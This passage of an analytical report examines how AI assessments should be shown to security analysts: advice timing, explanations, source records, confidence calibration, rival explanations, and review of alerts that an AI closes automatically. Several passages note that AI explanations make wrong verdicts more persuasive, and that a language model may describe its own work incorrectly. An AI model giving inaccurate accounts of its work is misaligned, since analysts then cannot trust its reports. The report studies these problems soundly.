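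*Bias by Necessity* (2026) reports a more general test of order, with 312 people recruited online. When participants saw an anchor before the relevant information, their estimates covered 51% of the distance from the anchor to the true value. When they saw it afterwards, the estimates covered 68%, so a late anchor still had an effect, but a weaker one. The exact size of the difference is doubtful, because the paper's effect size (0.52) is smaller than its averages and standard deviations imply (about 0.8). Fogliato and colleagues also cite two earlier experiments with lay participants. Predicting before seeing the AI's recommendation improved performance marginally in one and made no difference in the other.

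### Making people think before they get advice

*To Trust or to Think* (Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos, 2021) tested three ways of delaying advice on 199 people recruited online. Participants looked at photographs of meals, picked the ingredient highest in carbohydrates and chose a replacement with a similar flavour. A simulated AI identified the wrong ingredient in a quarter of the meals. Some participants worked alone, and some saw the AI's suggestion and explanation at once. Others had to answer before seeing the suggestion, click a button to see it or wait 30 seconds for it. Each person tried two designs.

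| | No AI | AI at once | Delayed AI (all three designs) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Picked the right ingredient, all meals | 42% | 56% | 57% |
| Picked the right ingredient when the AI was wrong | 49% | 8% | 27% |
| Followed the AI when it was wrong | – | 64% | 48% |

When the AI was wrong, showing its advice immediately lowered the share of right answers by 41 percentage points. Delaying the advice recovered 19 of those points. The experiment found no clear difference between the three delayed designs, so a button may work about as well as a recorded answer.

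Delaying the AI's advice did not improve overall accuracy, possibly because people did worse when the AI was right. The averages imply that, in those cases, they picked the right ingredient about 72% of the time if they saw the advice at once and 67% if they saw it later. If that gap is real, delaying the advice reduces the total number of right answers whenever the AI is wrong less than about a fifth of the time. A SOC might still accept the delay if the errors it prevents are missed attacks and the errors it adds are false alarms.

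Buçinca and colleagues found that people who liked and trusted the system more did worse when it was wrong. A manager who chooses a design by asking analysts which one they prefer may therefore pick one that protects them poorly. The researchers also conclude that people like the most protective designs least, but the evidence for this is less clear. Participants rated the delayed designs as more complex (2.95 out of 5, compared with 2.64), but their ratings of trust and preference were only slightly lower, and that difference could be chance.

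The benefit may also depend on the analyst. When the AI was wrong, people who enjoy demanding thought improved from 2% to 11% at choosing both ingredients correctly, while others went from 3% to 6%, which was not a clear improvement. Both groups gained about equally in picking the ingredient to remove. *First Impressions* (2026), a study of AI summaries in online shopping, cites another experiment in which guided reflection on an AI's explanations reduced over-reliance and improved predictions of diabetes.

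### Showing the assessment but adding time

A SOC could also keep showing the assessment first and make analysts spend longer on it. In *Deciding Fast and Slow*, Rastogi, Zhang and colleagues (2020) asked 47 people online to predict whether students would pass a course. Participants practised on 15 examples and were told that the AI was 85% accurate. They then saw 36 more students, each with the AI's prediction, and had to spend 10, 15, 20 or 25 seconds on each one. For eight students, the researchers had reversed the AI's correct prediction.

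Participants disagreed with 48% of the reversed predictions when they had 10 seconds and with 67% when they had 25. They disagreed with about 10% of the other predictions, however much time they had. Extra time seemed to help people reject bad advice without making them reject advice in general. The size of the benefit is very uncertain, since the data are consistent with a gain of 2 to 27 percentage points.

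In a second experiment with 479 people, the AI made its own mistakes and participants had some information that it lacked. On wrong predictions in which the AI had low confidence, the groups gave the right answer this often:

- 62% without AI
- 44% with AI, extra time and a label saying that the AI's confidence was low
- 38% with AI and extra time, but no label
- 36% with AI and the same time for every prediction.

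Extra time alone did little. No group received the label without the extra time, so the label may account for the whole improvement. Overall accuracy was between 61% and 62% in every group.

Participants who got extra time without a label also agreed less often with the AI's high-confidence predictions. They agreed 84% of the time, compared with about 88% in the groups whose time did not depend on the AI's confidence. Rastogi and colleagues suspect that the extra time on low-confidence predictions made the AI seem worse than it was. Software that slows analysts down on some alerts should therefore display the reason.

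### What comes closest to a test in a SOC

No published experiment seems to vary the timing of AI advice among working security analysts. *ContextBuddy* (2025) covers a related subject, a tool that suggests which context an analyst should look up for an intrusion alert. It compares several rules for accepting these suggestions, but it tests them on simulated analysts. In about 15 cases, a simulated analyst abandoned a correct decision after accepting a suggestion. The simulations cannot show how strongly a person would defend a first idea, but they show that extra context can overturn a correct decision even without human psychology.

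Hiding the verdict need not slow analysts much, since most of the gain in Microsoft's phishing trial came from handling the queue. It should protect analysts from a misleading explanation, but they would have to gather any useful evidence the explanation contains themselves. How much it protects them is unknown, because Bono gives no accuracy figures for the group that saw no verdicts. Unlike that group, analysts in a working SOC would also know that an AI had ordered the queue, so one who reached alert 412 could guess that the AI had given it a low score.

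If the AI's assessment appears only on request, it takes none of the analyst's time unless she chooses to see it. This arrangement fails if she asks before looking at anything else, because she then sees the assessment first, like the pilots who requested a route in the flight-planning experiment. Asking can also become a habit, as it did for the analyst in the study by Banstola and colleagues who came to use the Companion on every ticket. The arrangement also fails if a confident analyst misunderstands an alert and never asks about it.

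### Linear sequential unmasking

Forensic scientists have a formal version of own view first, called linear sequential unmasking. An examiner comparing a fingerprint from a crime scene with a suspect's would

1. study the print from the scene without seeing the suspect's
2. record what she finds and how confident she is
3. look at the suspect's print
4. record any changes to her first analysis, within set limits.

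A linear procedure keeps a fingerprint examiner from finding features in a smudged print only because the suspect's print has them. The FBI made such an error when it wrongly matched a print to Brandon Mayfield. According to *Biased and Biasing*, the official inquiry found circular reasoning, which is partly why the FBI's laboratory moved towards a linear procedure.

*Linear Sequential Unmasking–Expanded (LSU-E)* (Dror and Kukucka, 2021) extended the idea to expert decisions in general. Under LSU-E, an expert starts with the evidence itself, then receives other information in an order based on its objectivity, relevance and potential to bias. In an example from *Evaluating the validity of testimony*, a handwriting expert examines the disputed document before seeing the suspect's handwriting. *A practical tool for information management in forensic decisions* (Quigley-McBride, Dror and colleagues,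 2022) provides a worksheet for planning this order in real cases.

There is good evidence that the order of information can change decisions, but much less evidence that this procedure improves them. *Decision-making at the crime scene* (Udo, van der Kemp and de Poot, 2026) reviews an experiment in which English investigators examined a killing that could have been a burglary or a domestic homicide. One group wrote down what they thought had happened before seeing rapid test results about who had left certain traces, and the other group saw the results first. After seeing the results, nearly everyone who had written first changed their account to a burglary, which was correct, and this group was right more often than the other. The group that saw the results first may have had too much information to combine at once. But these investigators did not follow the full procedure, which Udo and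 colleagues say nobody has tested with crime scene investigators.

They also doubt that investigators could work without context, which often helps them interpret a trace. Analysts need context too. An examiner can describe a fingerprint without knowing whether the suspect confessed, but an analyst can tell little from a sign-in at 02:40 until she knows whether the employee is travelling. The travel calendar is relevant evidence, but it may also bias her towards closing the alert.

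A SOC could therefore delay showing the AI's conclusions but keep the facts available. In the mailbox case, the analyst would read the sign-in and mailbox logs, look up the employee's travel and usual behaviour, and record a provisional verdict before seeing the AI's title and explanation. It would make no sense here to limit changes to that verdict, because an analyst who learns of an attack late should still report it.

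### Can a provisional view become an anchor?

An analyst who has written "routine travel" may defend that judgement even when the AI's contrary verdict is correct. The veterinary radiologists made few revisions, which supports this objection, and so does another experiment that Udo and colleagues review. In that experiment, investigators who had wrongly judged a scene to be a suicide received a report from investigative psychologists that could have corrected them. They were very confident, and none changed their minds.

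The English investigators, by contrast, readily changed their accounts. This may be because they received new test results about the traces, while the others received a report that interpreted behaviour. An AI verdict is also an interpretation, so an analyst may ignore it even if she would respond to a log she hadn't seen before.

The objection shows that recording a view first does not reliably make analysts reason better about the AI's advice. But it does give the SOC two independent judgements. If they conflict, the software can send the alert to a second analyst, who may spot an attack even if the first refuses to change her mind. The records would also show how often analysts are right without the AI, which the SOC needs to know to judge whether they rely on it too much.

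Another safeguard is for the analyst to record two possible explanations and what each should have left in the logs. Udo and colleagues describe Dutch work on a similar method for crime scenes. If the thief wanted to redirect invoices, the analyst would expect more activity in the mailbox. If he wanted the company's files, she would expect him to have used something he found in them, perhaps a password. Looking for signs of that could lead her to alert 5. However, there is little evidence that such methods work, and scoring rival explanations did not significantly reduce anchoring in the battleship experiment.

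Delaying the AI's assessment also gives attackers more time, since thirty seconds on each of 500 alerts adds up to more than four hours of work. In the earlier queue, analysts with misleading explanations opened eight of ten attacks and caught six, or 75% of those they opened. If a slower procedure let them open only seven, they would have to recognise six of the seven, or 86%, to catch as many.

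In a single urgent incident, the analyst can often act before she knows what caused it. Resetting the finance employee's password and ending her sessions takes minutes and does little harm if the employee turns out to be travelling. Cutting off the payroll server on suspicion alone would do far more harm. After the reset, the analyst can investigate with less time pressure, as long as the SOC keeps the incident open.

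### Which alerts could bear the delay?

No SOC experiment has tested how to divide alerts between the four arrangements, so the following division is an inference from the studies above.

| Kind of alert | Arrangement | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Damage spreading by the minute, such as ransomware | Assessment first, with immediate containment | A few minutes matter more than a full explanation |
| Frequent, minor alerts on which the AI has a good measured record | Assessment first or on request | Short delays add up, and mistakes cost little |
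| Slow or finished activity involving critical systems or powerful accounts, such as alert 5 | Own view first | A miss is expensive, and the alert may already have waited for hours |
| A small random sample of non-urgent alerts | Verdict hidden | The SOC learns what analysts conclude without the AI |

The radiologists' results raise a doubt about having analysts form their own view first on the most serious alerts. On findings that needed immediate care, the two groups reported almost the same share of the AI's flags (67% and 65%), perhaps because radiologists are careful with such findings anyway. Fogliato and colleagues made this comparison only after seeing their main results, so it is tentative. A serious alert may also be harder for an analyst to recognise than a dangerous condition is for a radiologist, as with alert 5, which looks like a nightly backup.

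The software should decide when to show the AI's assessment based on the type of alert, the system and the account, never on the AI's verdict. If it delayed only benign verdicts, analysts would soon learn that an empty panel means "benign".

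## What should the analyst be shown, and how can local knowledge get in?

The content of the AI's assessment matters regardless of when the analyst sees it. In the mailbox case, the incident page shows a title, a summary, a verdict and a suggested password reset. A designer could add the AI's reasons, the log lines behind each claim, a confidence score or a list of what the software did not check. Researchers have tested only some of these additions, mostly on people who are not security analysts. A written explanation of the AI's reasons is the most obvious addition, but it can make a wrong verdict more convincing.

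### Explanations support wrong answers too

Kim, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues (2025), in *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*, gave 308 US adults eight hard questions with two possible answers each, such as whether lungs or skin contain more water. Each question came with an AI's answer, which was wrong half the time. The researchers varied what accompanied the answer:

| Shown with the answer | Agreed when the AI was right | Agreed when the AI was wrong |
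|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 67% | 78% |
| Explanation | 78% | 83% |
| Links to sources | 73% | 68% |
| Explanation and links | 80% | 77% |

When people saw the answer alone, they agreed more with wrong answers than with right ones, because the researchers had picked questions that most people get wrong. Adding an explanation raised agreement with both right and wrong answers. The rise of about 5 points on wrong answers could by itself be due to chance, but the explanation also made people less inclined to ask follow-up questions. Without sources, 65% said they would probably ask one about a wrong answer that had no explanation, compared with 28% when it had one. For an analyst, a follow-up question might lead to alert 5.

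Nguyen, Mai Xuan and colleagues (2026) found a similar problem with intrusion alerts in *Conversational versus Dashboard Explainable AI for UAV Intrusion Detection*. They asked 57 people with some knowledge of AI to check 20 verdicts, six of them wrong, on alerts from drone networks. One group saw only the verdict. A second also had a dashboard of charts showing which measurements had influenced the verdict, and a third could ask a chatbot about the same information. Participants answered before and after using what they had been given.

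| | Verdict alone | Dashboard | Chatbot |
|---|---|---|---|
| Final answers that agreed with the AI | 74% | 86% | 89% |
| Correct final answers | 62% | 74% | 71% |
| Kept a correct first answer when the AI was wrong | 57% | 29% | 11% |
| Gave up a wrong first answer when the AI was right | 35% | 50% | 48% |

Explanations improved accuracy, but someone who accepted all 20 verdicts without reading them would have scored 70%, about the same as the chatbot group. If participants could only accept or reject a verdict, the first two rows imply that those with explanations accepted about 13 of the 14 correct verdicts, while those without accepted 10.6. All three groups accepted between four and five of the six wrong ones. Explanations therefore did less harm to final answers than the third row suggests, perhaps because the groups' first answers differed. With 19 people in each group, the difference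 between dashboard and chatbot could be due to chance.

*Too Much to Trust?* (Rastogi, Pant and colleagues, 2025) surveyed 248 SOC practitioners and interviewed 24. Practitioners said they wanted explanations, and that they would accept less accurate AI output if the explanation seemed relevant and backed by evidence. These are self-reports rather than observations of analysts handling real alerts, but they suggest, worryingly, that a good explanation can lead analysts to accept a poor verdict.

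Asking people which explanations they find useful won't necessarily identify the ones that help them judge when to trust an AI. In *Even explanations will not help in trusting [this] fundamentally biased system* (2025), an experiment on predictive policing, participants rated some types of explanation as more useful than no explanation, but no type had a clear effect on whether they trusted the AI when they should.

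### Source records beside each claim

In an example of the kind of explanation they recommend, Rastogi and colleagues turn three log lines into a story. The story begins with "brute-force access", meaning that someone guessed passwords until one worked, and ends with a possible theft of data. But the log contains only one failed password, and no line shows that a guess succeeded. The story also cites an attack technique for Windows, although the log lines come from a Unix-like system. An analyst who saw each line beside the claim based on it could notice both mistakes.

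Kim and colleagues' results give qualified support for showing sources. Without an explanation, links to sources reduced agreement with wrong answers by 10 points. With an explanation, links only brought agreement back to about the level for an answer shown alone. Participants opened a link in 26% of the cases that included links, and 189 of the 308 never opened one. When the AI was wrong, those who opened a link gave the right answer 37% of the time, compared with 24% for those who did not, but the people who opened links may have been more careful to begin with.

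A security product could avoid some of this by showing the decisive log line on the page, so analysts can check a claim at a glance. The screenshots at the university SOC did roughly this, but a genuine record can still be irrelevant, so each one should be placed beside a specific claim. In the experiment, the links were listed after the answer.

Details can also expose a bad explanation. In Kim and colleagues' experiment, three of the 12 explanations for wrong answers contradicted themselves. One claimed that more than two thirds of South Americans live in Brazil, then gave populations of 213 million for Brazil and 430 million for the continent, which is about half. Participants agreed with 70% of the answers whose explanations contradicted themselves and 83% of those with consistent explanations. A summary titled "compromised mailbox" that keeps the figure of 400 opened files gives the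 analyst a similar chance to spot a mismatch. Software that leaves out awkward details to make the summary read better removes that chance.

### What the software did not check

A benign verdict can rest on a search that found nothing because the logs were missing. The page should therefore distinguish three results that a summary easily merges into "no suspicious activity found":

- The search ran on complete logs and found nothing.
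- The search failed, or the logs were missing for some of the period.
- The software never ran the search.

In the invented intrusion, the page would show that no remote-access gateway logs had arrived since midnight and that nobody had checked what the 400 files contained. An ordinary program should compile this list from the record of searches, as in AIDA, because a language model may describe its own work incorrectly.

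The list also has to be short, because an analyst who sees the same 30 warnings on every page will stop reading them. An investigation leaves thousands of things unchecked, so a workable rule is to include only gaps that could change the verdict or the response. Rajhans (2026), in *Human-Centered Explainability in AI-Enhanced UI Security Interfaces*, similarly proposes telling analysts about a model's blind spots, such as a device type missing from its training data, but did not test the idea. No published experiment seems to measure whether such a list makes analysts search further.

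### When does a confidence score mean what it says?

A confidence score is *calibrated* if it matches how often the AI turns out to be right. Among alerts with an 80% chance of being an attack, 80% should be attacks. Suppose a SOC looks back at 1,300 alerts whose true cause it now knows:

| Tool's score | Alerts | Real attacks | Actual share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 100 | 80 | 80% |
| 50% | 200 | 60 | 30% |
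| 5% | 1,000 | 100 | 10% |

This tool's scores are too high for the first two groups and too low for the third. To calibrate it, the SOC would display 80%, 30% and 10% instead. The order of the alerts stays the same, so the tool gets no better at telling attacks from harmless activity. A tool that scored every alert at 18%, the overall share of attacks, would be perfectly calibrated but wouldn't help analysts choose which to open. The corrected scores may also be wrong at another organisation if attacks are rarer there or its common activities are different.

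Even a calibrated score does not tell an analyst what to do. An alert with a 10% chance of being an attack is probably harmless, but she may still need to open it. Chowdhury and Tanvir (2026), in *Decision-Aware Trust Signal Alignment for SOC Alert Triage*, propose showing the score together with a recommendation based on the cost of each mistake. The reasoning is the same as for the points in Microsoft's trial. If *p* is the chance of an attack, escalating is the cheaper choice when

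*p* ≥ cost of a false alarm / (cost of a false alarm + cost of a miss)

If a miss is ten times as bad as a false alarm, the threshold for escalating an alert is 1/11, or 9.1%. Using the raw score of 5%, the SOC would close the 1,000 alerts in the bottom row of the table, resulting in 100 misses, which are as bad as 1,000 false alarms. Using the calibrated 10%, it would escalate them, resulting in 900 false alarms. The rule assumes that the SOC has time to investigate every alert above the threshold, and many SOCs do not.

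Chowdhury and Tanvir tested the idea on a public set of network records with two detection models, a simple statistical one (logistic regression) and a collection of decision trees (random forest). Fixed rules took the place of analysts:

| Rule | Logistic regression: misses | False alarms | Random forest: misses | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Escalate at a raw score of 50% | 23,693 | 12,959 | 27,400 | 12,034 |
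| Escalate at a raw score of 70% | 32,490 | 9,285 | 27,509 | 7,681 |
| Escalate at a calibrated score of 9.1% | 2,286 | 20,396 | 77 | 18,007 |

The last rule prevented nearly all the random forest's misses but added about 6,000 false alarms. Most of this change is to be expected when the threshold drops from 50% to 9.1%. Comparing the three rules does not separate the effect of calibration from that of the lower threshold, because the last rule changes both. The last rule also included a safeguard that escalated uncertain alerts, defined as those with calibrated scores between 45% and 55%, but it could not have changed any decision because those alerts were already above 9.1%.

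The 70% rule represents an analyst who sees a raw score and acts only when it is high. Chowdhury and Tanvir chose that figure themselves, so the simulation does not show how people would react to either display. They also describe a study in which 25 students and 15 practitioners would judge the same alerts with different displays. Some sentences in the paper suggest that the participants had already been recruited, but Chowdhury and Tanvir also call the study future work, citing limited resources and the need for ethics approval. They report no results from it.

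Studies with people provide a little evidence. In *Deciding Fast and Slow*, labelling the AI's low-confidence predictions seemed to help people reject wrong ones. Rajhans, who works for the security company Palo Alto Networks, had 12 security analysts and 12 students judge 16 alerts each. They were right 65% of the time when they saw only the AI's confidence, 71% with two or three sentences of reasons, 78% with a statement of what would have changed the AI's recommendation, and 82% with a confidence bar and reasons available on a click. But no group worked without explanations, and Rajhans does not report results separately for right and wrong recommendations. The best display may therefore have helped people mainly by persuading them to accept good advice.

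Analysts also need to see which claim a confidence score refers to. An AI could be 95% sure that an attacker has taken over the finance employee's mailbox, and be right, without having considered whether the attacker got into anything else.

### A rival explanation

The page could offer a second explanation beside the AI's preferred one, with the evidence that would favour each. In the mailbox case, the comparison might look like this:

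| Evidence | He wants to redirect invoices | He wants the company's files |
|---|---|---|
| Rule forwarding invoices | Expected | Possible |
| 400 files opened in ten minutes | Surprising | Expected |
| Fake login page sent to 30 colleagues | Possible | Possible |
| Login elsewhere with a password from the files | Surprising | Expected, but nobody has searched |

The third row does not help, because both explanations account for it about equally well. The last row is the most useful, since it shows the analyst what to search for next.

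Experiments offer only modest support for such comparisons. Looking for objections to a suggested price weakened its influence on the car experts, but scoring rival explanations had no clear benefit in the battleship experiment. One likely reason is that a person's bias also affects how she fills in the table. If she believes the thief wanted invoices, she may write "possible" instead of "surprising" beside the 400 files.

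However, the battleship experiment could not test the benefit of the last row, because its participants all received the same evidence, whereas an analyst chooses what to look up. Even if a comparison does not change how she weighs the evidence, it might lead her to open a log she would otherwise not have opened. This is a reasonable hope, but it should be tested.

The software can also choose a useless alternative explanation. If the alternative to "compromised mailbox" is "employee travelling", the analyst will reject it in seconds and feel more certain of the first explanation. The alternative should predict a different next step by the attacker or require a different response. It may need to come from a separate list of common attack paths, because a language model that has just generated an argument for one explanation may produce a weak alternative.

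AI can instead present evidence for and against each possibility without recommending one. *ContextBuddy* gave human participants such a display, but apparently in every condition, so the study does not show whether it helped.

### Alerts left out and actions kept apart

None of these additions would reveal alert 5 if the page covered only the four linked alerts, so the page could also list alerts that were nearly included in the incident. It can't list every alert from around that time, because at 10,000 alerts a day, about 118 arrive in the 17 minutes between alert 4 and alert 5. A filter might keep only those that involve a critical system or a powerful account, and show two or three with the reason each was left out of the incident, such as "no shared account, device or address".

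Practitioners interviewed by Rastogi and colleagues wanted something similar, complaining that tools explain alerts one at a time while analysts have to work out how several fit together. But a story that joins alerts too readily would make an unrelated backup task look like part of an attack. Labelling alert 5 as unlinked lets the analyst decide whether it belongs with the others.

The same practitioners wanted immediate actions near the top of the page. This conflicts with separating findings from recommendations, which is meant to make analysts decide what happened before deciding what to do. Analysts at the university SOC often kept the AI's evidence and deleted its advice, so the two can be separated in practice. No experiment seems to have compared pages with and without this separation.

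A compromise is to put urgent, easily reversible steps at the top and all other steps below the findings. Each step should also have a note on its limits. For example, "Reset the password and end open sessions" would be followed by "does not affect any other account". The analyst could then act at once without taking the reset as proof that the incident was over.

### How ContextBuddy learns where to look

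Much of what an analyst needs to know is about her own organisation. ContextBuddy tries to capture part of this knowledge by learning which information analysts look up for different kinds of alert. Its developers had no suitable records of real investigations, so they first trained simulated analysts on two public sets of network traffic. These programs could request groups of measurements, such as packet counts or the contents of messages, before classifying an alert. Training rewarded correct and confident answers and penalised repeated requests.

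ContextBuddy then learned to imitate the simulated analysts. In the version that worked best, one program proposes what to look up, and it improves until a second program has difficulty telling its proposals from the simulated analysts' choices. With ContextBuddy's suggestions, the simulated analysts' F1 scores rose by 2.5% on one dataset and 9% on the other.

Thirteen people then tried it, 12 of whom had never used an intrusion detection system. Each classified four alerts in each of three conditions:

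| | All information | Only what ContextBuddy selected | Selection, with the option to see everything |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct answers | 65% | 87% | 65% |
| Seconds per alert | 187 | 142 | 183 |

The improvement was from 34 correct answers out of 52 to 45. It came from removing information, since participants in the second condition saw only what ContextBuddy had kept. That may help beginners facing dozens of measurements, but an experienced analyst could lose the one item she needed. The third condition always came last, so tiredness may explain some of its poor result. Accuracy on the alert that the AI had wrongly cleared fell from 85% with all the information to 62% in that condition, a difference of only three people.

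The test also involved little local knowledge. The developers had removed the addresses from the data, which didn't include who owned a machine or when the backups ran. ContextBuddy learned which measurements to read, but not local facts such as that students at a particular university open tunnels.

### When a system learns the analysts' blind spots

Suppose real analysts at the company have closed 200 alerts about scheduled tasks without opening the gateway logs. A system that imitates them will learn not to suggest those logs. The records can't show whether the logs would have helped, because they contain no case in which an analyst opened them. The analysts' habit then reinforces itself, as with AACT's scores.

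Imitating several analysts helps if their habits differ. ContextBuddy did better when it imitated three types of simulated analyst together than when it imitated one, and it often suggested information that an individual analyst had not collected. But it cannot suggest information that none of them collects. The simulated analysts also learned from correct answers, which real analysts may never receive.

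A SOC could counter this by occasionally having analysts check a log outside their usual routine and recording whether it changed the verdict. This takes considerable work. If the gateway logs would change the verdict on one closed backup alert in 100, analysts would have to check about 300 to have a 95% chance of finding at least one. It may take less work for a senior analyst to write a rule that the gateway logs must be checked for any new task on a critical server.

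Written local knowledge needs similar care. The practitioners in *Too Much to Trust?* wanted explanations to include the importance of a machine, the role of a user and what is normal for both. A note such as "backup tasks are harmless" is a poor way to provide this, because it gives a conclusion and applies everywhere. A better note would state that the backup account schedules tasks from the backup server between 01:00 and 02:00, name the person who confirmed this and give a date for checking it again. The software can then compare alert 5 with the note and find that neither the time nor the machine matches. The page should show any note that influences a verdict, so that an analyst can object if it is out of date. The same applies to instructions that analysts edit themselves, as some did at the university.

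These facts also have to appear where the analyst is working. According to Ndichu and colleagues, two of the main obstacles to useful explanations are poor integration with existing tools and explanations that do not correspond to security concepts. "Payroll server, critical, no backup due at 03:48" means more to a first-tier analyst than a chart of how strongly each measurement influenced a score.

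### A redesigned page for the mailbox incident

| Part of the page | What it shows | Support |
|---|---|---|
| Title | "New-country sign-in, forwarding rule, 400 files opened, 30 links sent" | Reasoned proposal |
| Findings | Each claim with its log line beside it | An experiment with lay people supports source links; printing the line itself is a proposal |
| Gaps | "Gateway logs missing since midnight. Contents of opened files not checked." | Reasoned proposal; tests of AI agents show only that the AI misreads empty searches |
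| Two explanations | Invoices or company files, and what to search for to tell them apart | Mixed experiments, with little or no reduction in anchoring from scoring evidence |
| Confidence | "30 of the last 50 similar incidents were attacks. Activity outside the mailbox not assessed." | Weak experimental support for marking low confidence; the wording is a proposal |
| Alerts left out | "03:48, new task on payroll server. No shared account, device or address." | Reasoned proposal |
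| Local facts | "Payroll server: critical. Backups run 01:00–02:00 from the backup server." | Practitioners ask for such facts; their effect on verdicts is untested |
| Actions | "Reset password and end sessions. Does not affect other accounts." | Reasoned proposal |

Eight parts are too many for one screen. Practitioners told Rastogi and colleagues that they skip long explanations during triage, and Rajhans's participants did best when further reasons were one click away. The first screen could show the title, the urgent action, the main findings, the gaps and the alerts left out. The two explanations could open when the analyst is about to close the incident, and the AI's verdict could appear after she has recorded her own.

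With this page, she resets the password within minutes and then sees that someone opened 400 files and nobody knows what was in them. Just below that, the page shows a task on the payroll server at an hour when no backup runs. She still has to connect the two, and the page can still be incomplete. If the asset list wrongly marks the payroll server as an ordinary file server, and the filter does not treat the backup account as powerful, the list of alerts left out will not include alert 5.

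## Should people still check alerts that the AI has judged harmless?

A better incident page helps only with incidents that someone opens. Many products close the alerts they judge harmless before an analyst sees them, as Microsoft's phishing agent does with emails and AACT does with Sophos's alerts. In the invented intrusion, an AI that called alert 5 a "routine backup task" would close it, and the thief's task would stay on the payroll server. People who checked closed alerts might catch such mistakes, but nearly all the alerts they checked would be harmless.

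### The case for automatic closure

Bono calls automatic closure the "resolve-benign" protocol and bases his main argument for it on his own trial. Analysts who saw the agent's benign verdicts missed 46% of the attacks it had wrongly cleared, compared with 17% in the control group. He concludes that showing cleared emails to analysts takes up their time and adds little protection, because "analysts are likely to agree with the agent anyway".

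Analysts also have very little time. TechSpective's *Your SOC Is Investigating Less Than Half Its Alerts Every Day* (2026) reports that organisations in the Ponemon survey for Crogl had an average of seven people to handle 4,330 alerts a day. They investigated 37% of the alerts, or about 229 per person, which leaves about two minutes for each in an eight-hour day. SANS Institute, citing its 2025 survey of SOCs, says that nearly half of all alerts go uninvestigated. For many alerts, then, the realistic alternative to an AI's verdict is no investigation, so even an AI that misses one attack in five would catch attacks that analysts would otherwise miss.

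An article on the news site The Hacker News goes further, using Daniel Kahneman's distinction between fast, automatic thinking and slow, deliberate thinking. Its author argues that most triage is fast work, such as checking whether a login fits past behaviour, and that people who do it all day tire and start skipping alerts. The author therefore wants software to investigate every alert, close about 98% of them and pass the remaining 2% to analysts with the evidence already collected. The author also finds it significant that this 98% is close to the 95% of human thinking that Kahneman supposedly called automatic, but a figure about human thought is not evidence of how many alerts a SOC can safely close.

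### The claim of 54 hidden threats a year

The 98% comes from Intezer, a company that sells AI for investigating alerts. *Alert fatigue is costing you* (Schonberg, 2026) presents the company's analysis of more than 25 million alerts from its customers. Nearly 1% of confirmed incidents began as alerts that other tools had labelled low-severity or informational. Schonberg, who works in marketing at Intezer, says that at an organisation with 450,000 alerts, this amounts to about 50 real threats a year that a traditional SOC would never investigate.

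The Hacker News (2026) reports 54 hidden threats and describes them as 1% of the 450,000 alerts, but 1% of 450,000 is 4,500. The 1% refers to confirmed incidents, so 54 hidden threats would imply about 5,400 confirmed incidents a year, or 15 a day. At that rate, many of the incidents were probably minor.

Schonberg also gives nearly the same endpoint figure two different meanings. In one place, nearly 2% of confirmed endpoint incidents began as low-severity alerts; in another, 1.9% of low-severity endpoint alerts were real incidents. If the second statement is right, 100,000 such alerts would include 1,900 real incidents, whatever the total number of incidents.

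Intezer's own product investigated the alerts. The company says the product escalated fewer than 2% of them to a person and was right 98% of the time. At 450,000 alerts a year, 98% accuracy means 9,000 wrong verdicts. If the product wrongly called 0.012% of harmless alerts malicious, it would report about 54 false hidden "threats" a year. People may have checked the important cases, but Schonberg does not say how many.

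The claim that some attacks begin with an alert that looks minor is still plausible, and alert 5 would be an example. Intezer's data support looking at such alerts, but they don't show that an AI can safely make the final decision on them.

### The case for human review

People rarely notice when an alert has been wrongly closed. Wei and colleagues cite an IBM estimate that organisations take 241 days to identify and contain a breach. By then, few people will connect the breach to an alert that software closed months before. The Hacker News argues that if nobody investigates low-severity alerts, missed attacks never come to light and nobody corrects the rules that failed. The same argument applies to alerts that Intezer's product closes.

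Intezer's data include an example of automatic closure going wrong. Live memory scans linked to 82,000 endpoint alerts found 2,600 active infections. In 51% of these, the endpoint tool had already marked the threat as "mitigated". This again relies on Intezer's judgement of what counts as an infection, but it illustrates why a SOC should not treat a closed status as proof that the threat is gone.

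Organisations also change, so a decision to ignore an activity can outlast the reason for it. Dhananjeyan and Kumaran (2026), in *The Exclusion Ratchet*, studied nine years of changes to SigmaHQ, a public collection of detection rules. When a rule raises too many false alarms, its maintainers can add an exclusion, which stops it from alerting in certain circumstances. For example, one rule alerts when someone deletes or disables an important scheduled task. In December 2022, a maintainer excluded machine accounts from it because each upgrade of Microsoft's antivirus software was causing a false alarm. The decision was reasonable, but the rule doesn't specify when anyone should reconsider it.

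Across the collection, maintainers added exclusions 1,642 times and removed them 304 times. About 87% of exclusions were still in force after three years. They lasted just as long on rules that were the collection's only way to detect an attack technique. Of the exclusions based on a file's location or name, 64% would let an attacker without special privileges avoid the rule by choosing the right filename.

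People wrote these exclusions, so the study does not measure how AI verdicts go out of date. But an AI that has learned to close backup alerts has something like an exclusion, which is harder to find because it isn't written in a file. Ndichu and colleagues conclude that researchers have not yet built an auditable way to feed investigation outcomes back into detection without gradually suppressing too much or letting attackers create blind spots.

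A second AI can only partly replace human review, because different tools can miss the same attacks, as the five approaches tested with GPT-4.1 did. An analyst may also have information that the tools lack, such as when backups run.

### What would happen to 1,000 emails?

The trial's figures allow a rough comparison of three policies. Suppose users report 1,000 emails, 120 of them malicious (close to the 12% in Microsoft's original sample), and the AI's recall and precision are both 80%. Bono says these values are close to Microsoft's internal measurements on large samples. They are therefore more realistic than the agent's perfect record on the trial's 93 emails. Only 11 of those were malicious, and an agent that misses 20% of attacks would still catch all 11 about one time in twelve.

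The AI first divides the emails:

1. It flags 80% of the 120 malicious emails, which is 96, and clears the other 24.
2. The 96 make up 80% of all flagged emails, so it flags 120 in total, including 24 harmless ones.
3. It clears the remaining 880 emails, of which 24 are malicious and 856 harmless.

Under all three policies, analysts open the 120 flagged emails and see the AI's verdict. In the trial, analysts agreed with 88% of correct malicious verdicts, so they would miss 12% of the 96 flagged emails that are malicious, or about 11.5. They also agreed with 54% of wrong malicious verdicts, so they would raise about 13 false alarms on the 24 that are harmless. Checking all 120 would take about 5 hours, at 2.8 minutes for each malicious email and 1.8 for each harmless one.

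The policies differ in what happens to the 880 cleared emails:

- *Close them all.* The SOC misses all 24 malicious ones. With the 11.5 from the flagged emails, that makes about 36.
- *Review them with verdicts shown.* Analysts miss 46% of the 24, or 11, for a total of about 23. They also raise false alarms on 14% of the 856 harmless emails, or 120. At 1.8 minutes each, the 880 emails take about 26 hours.
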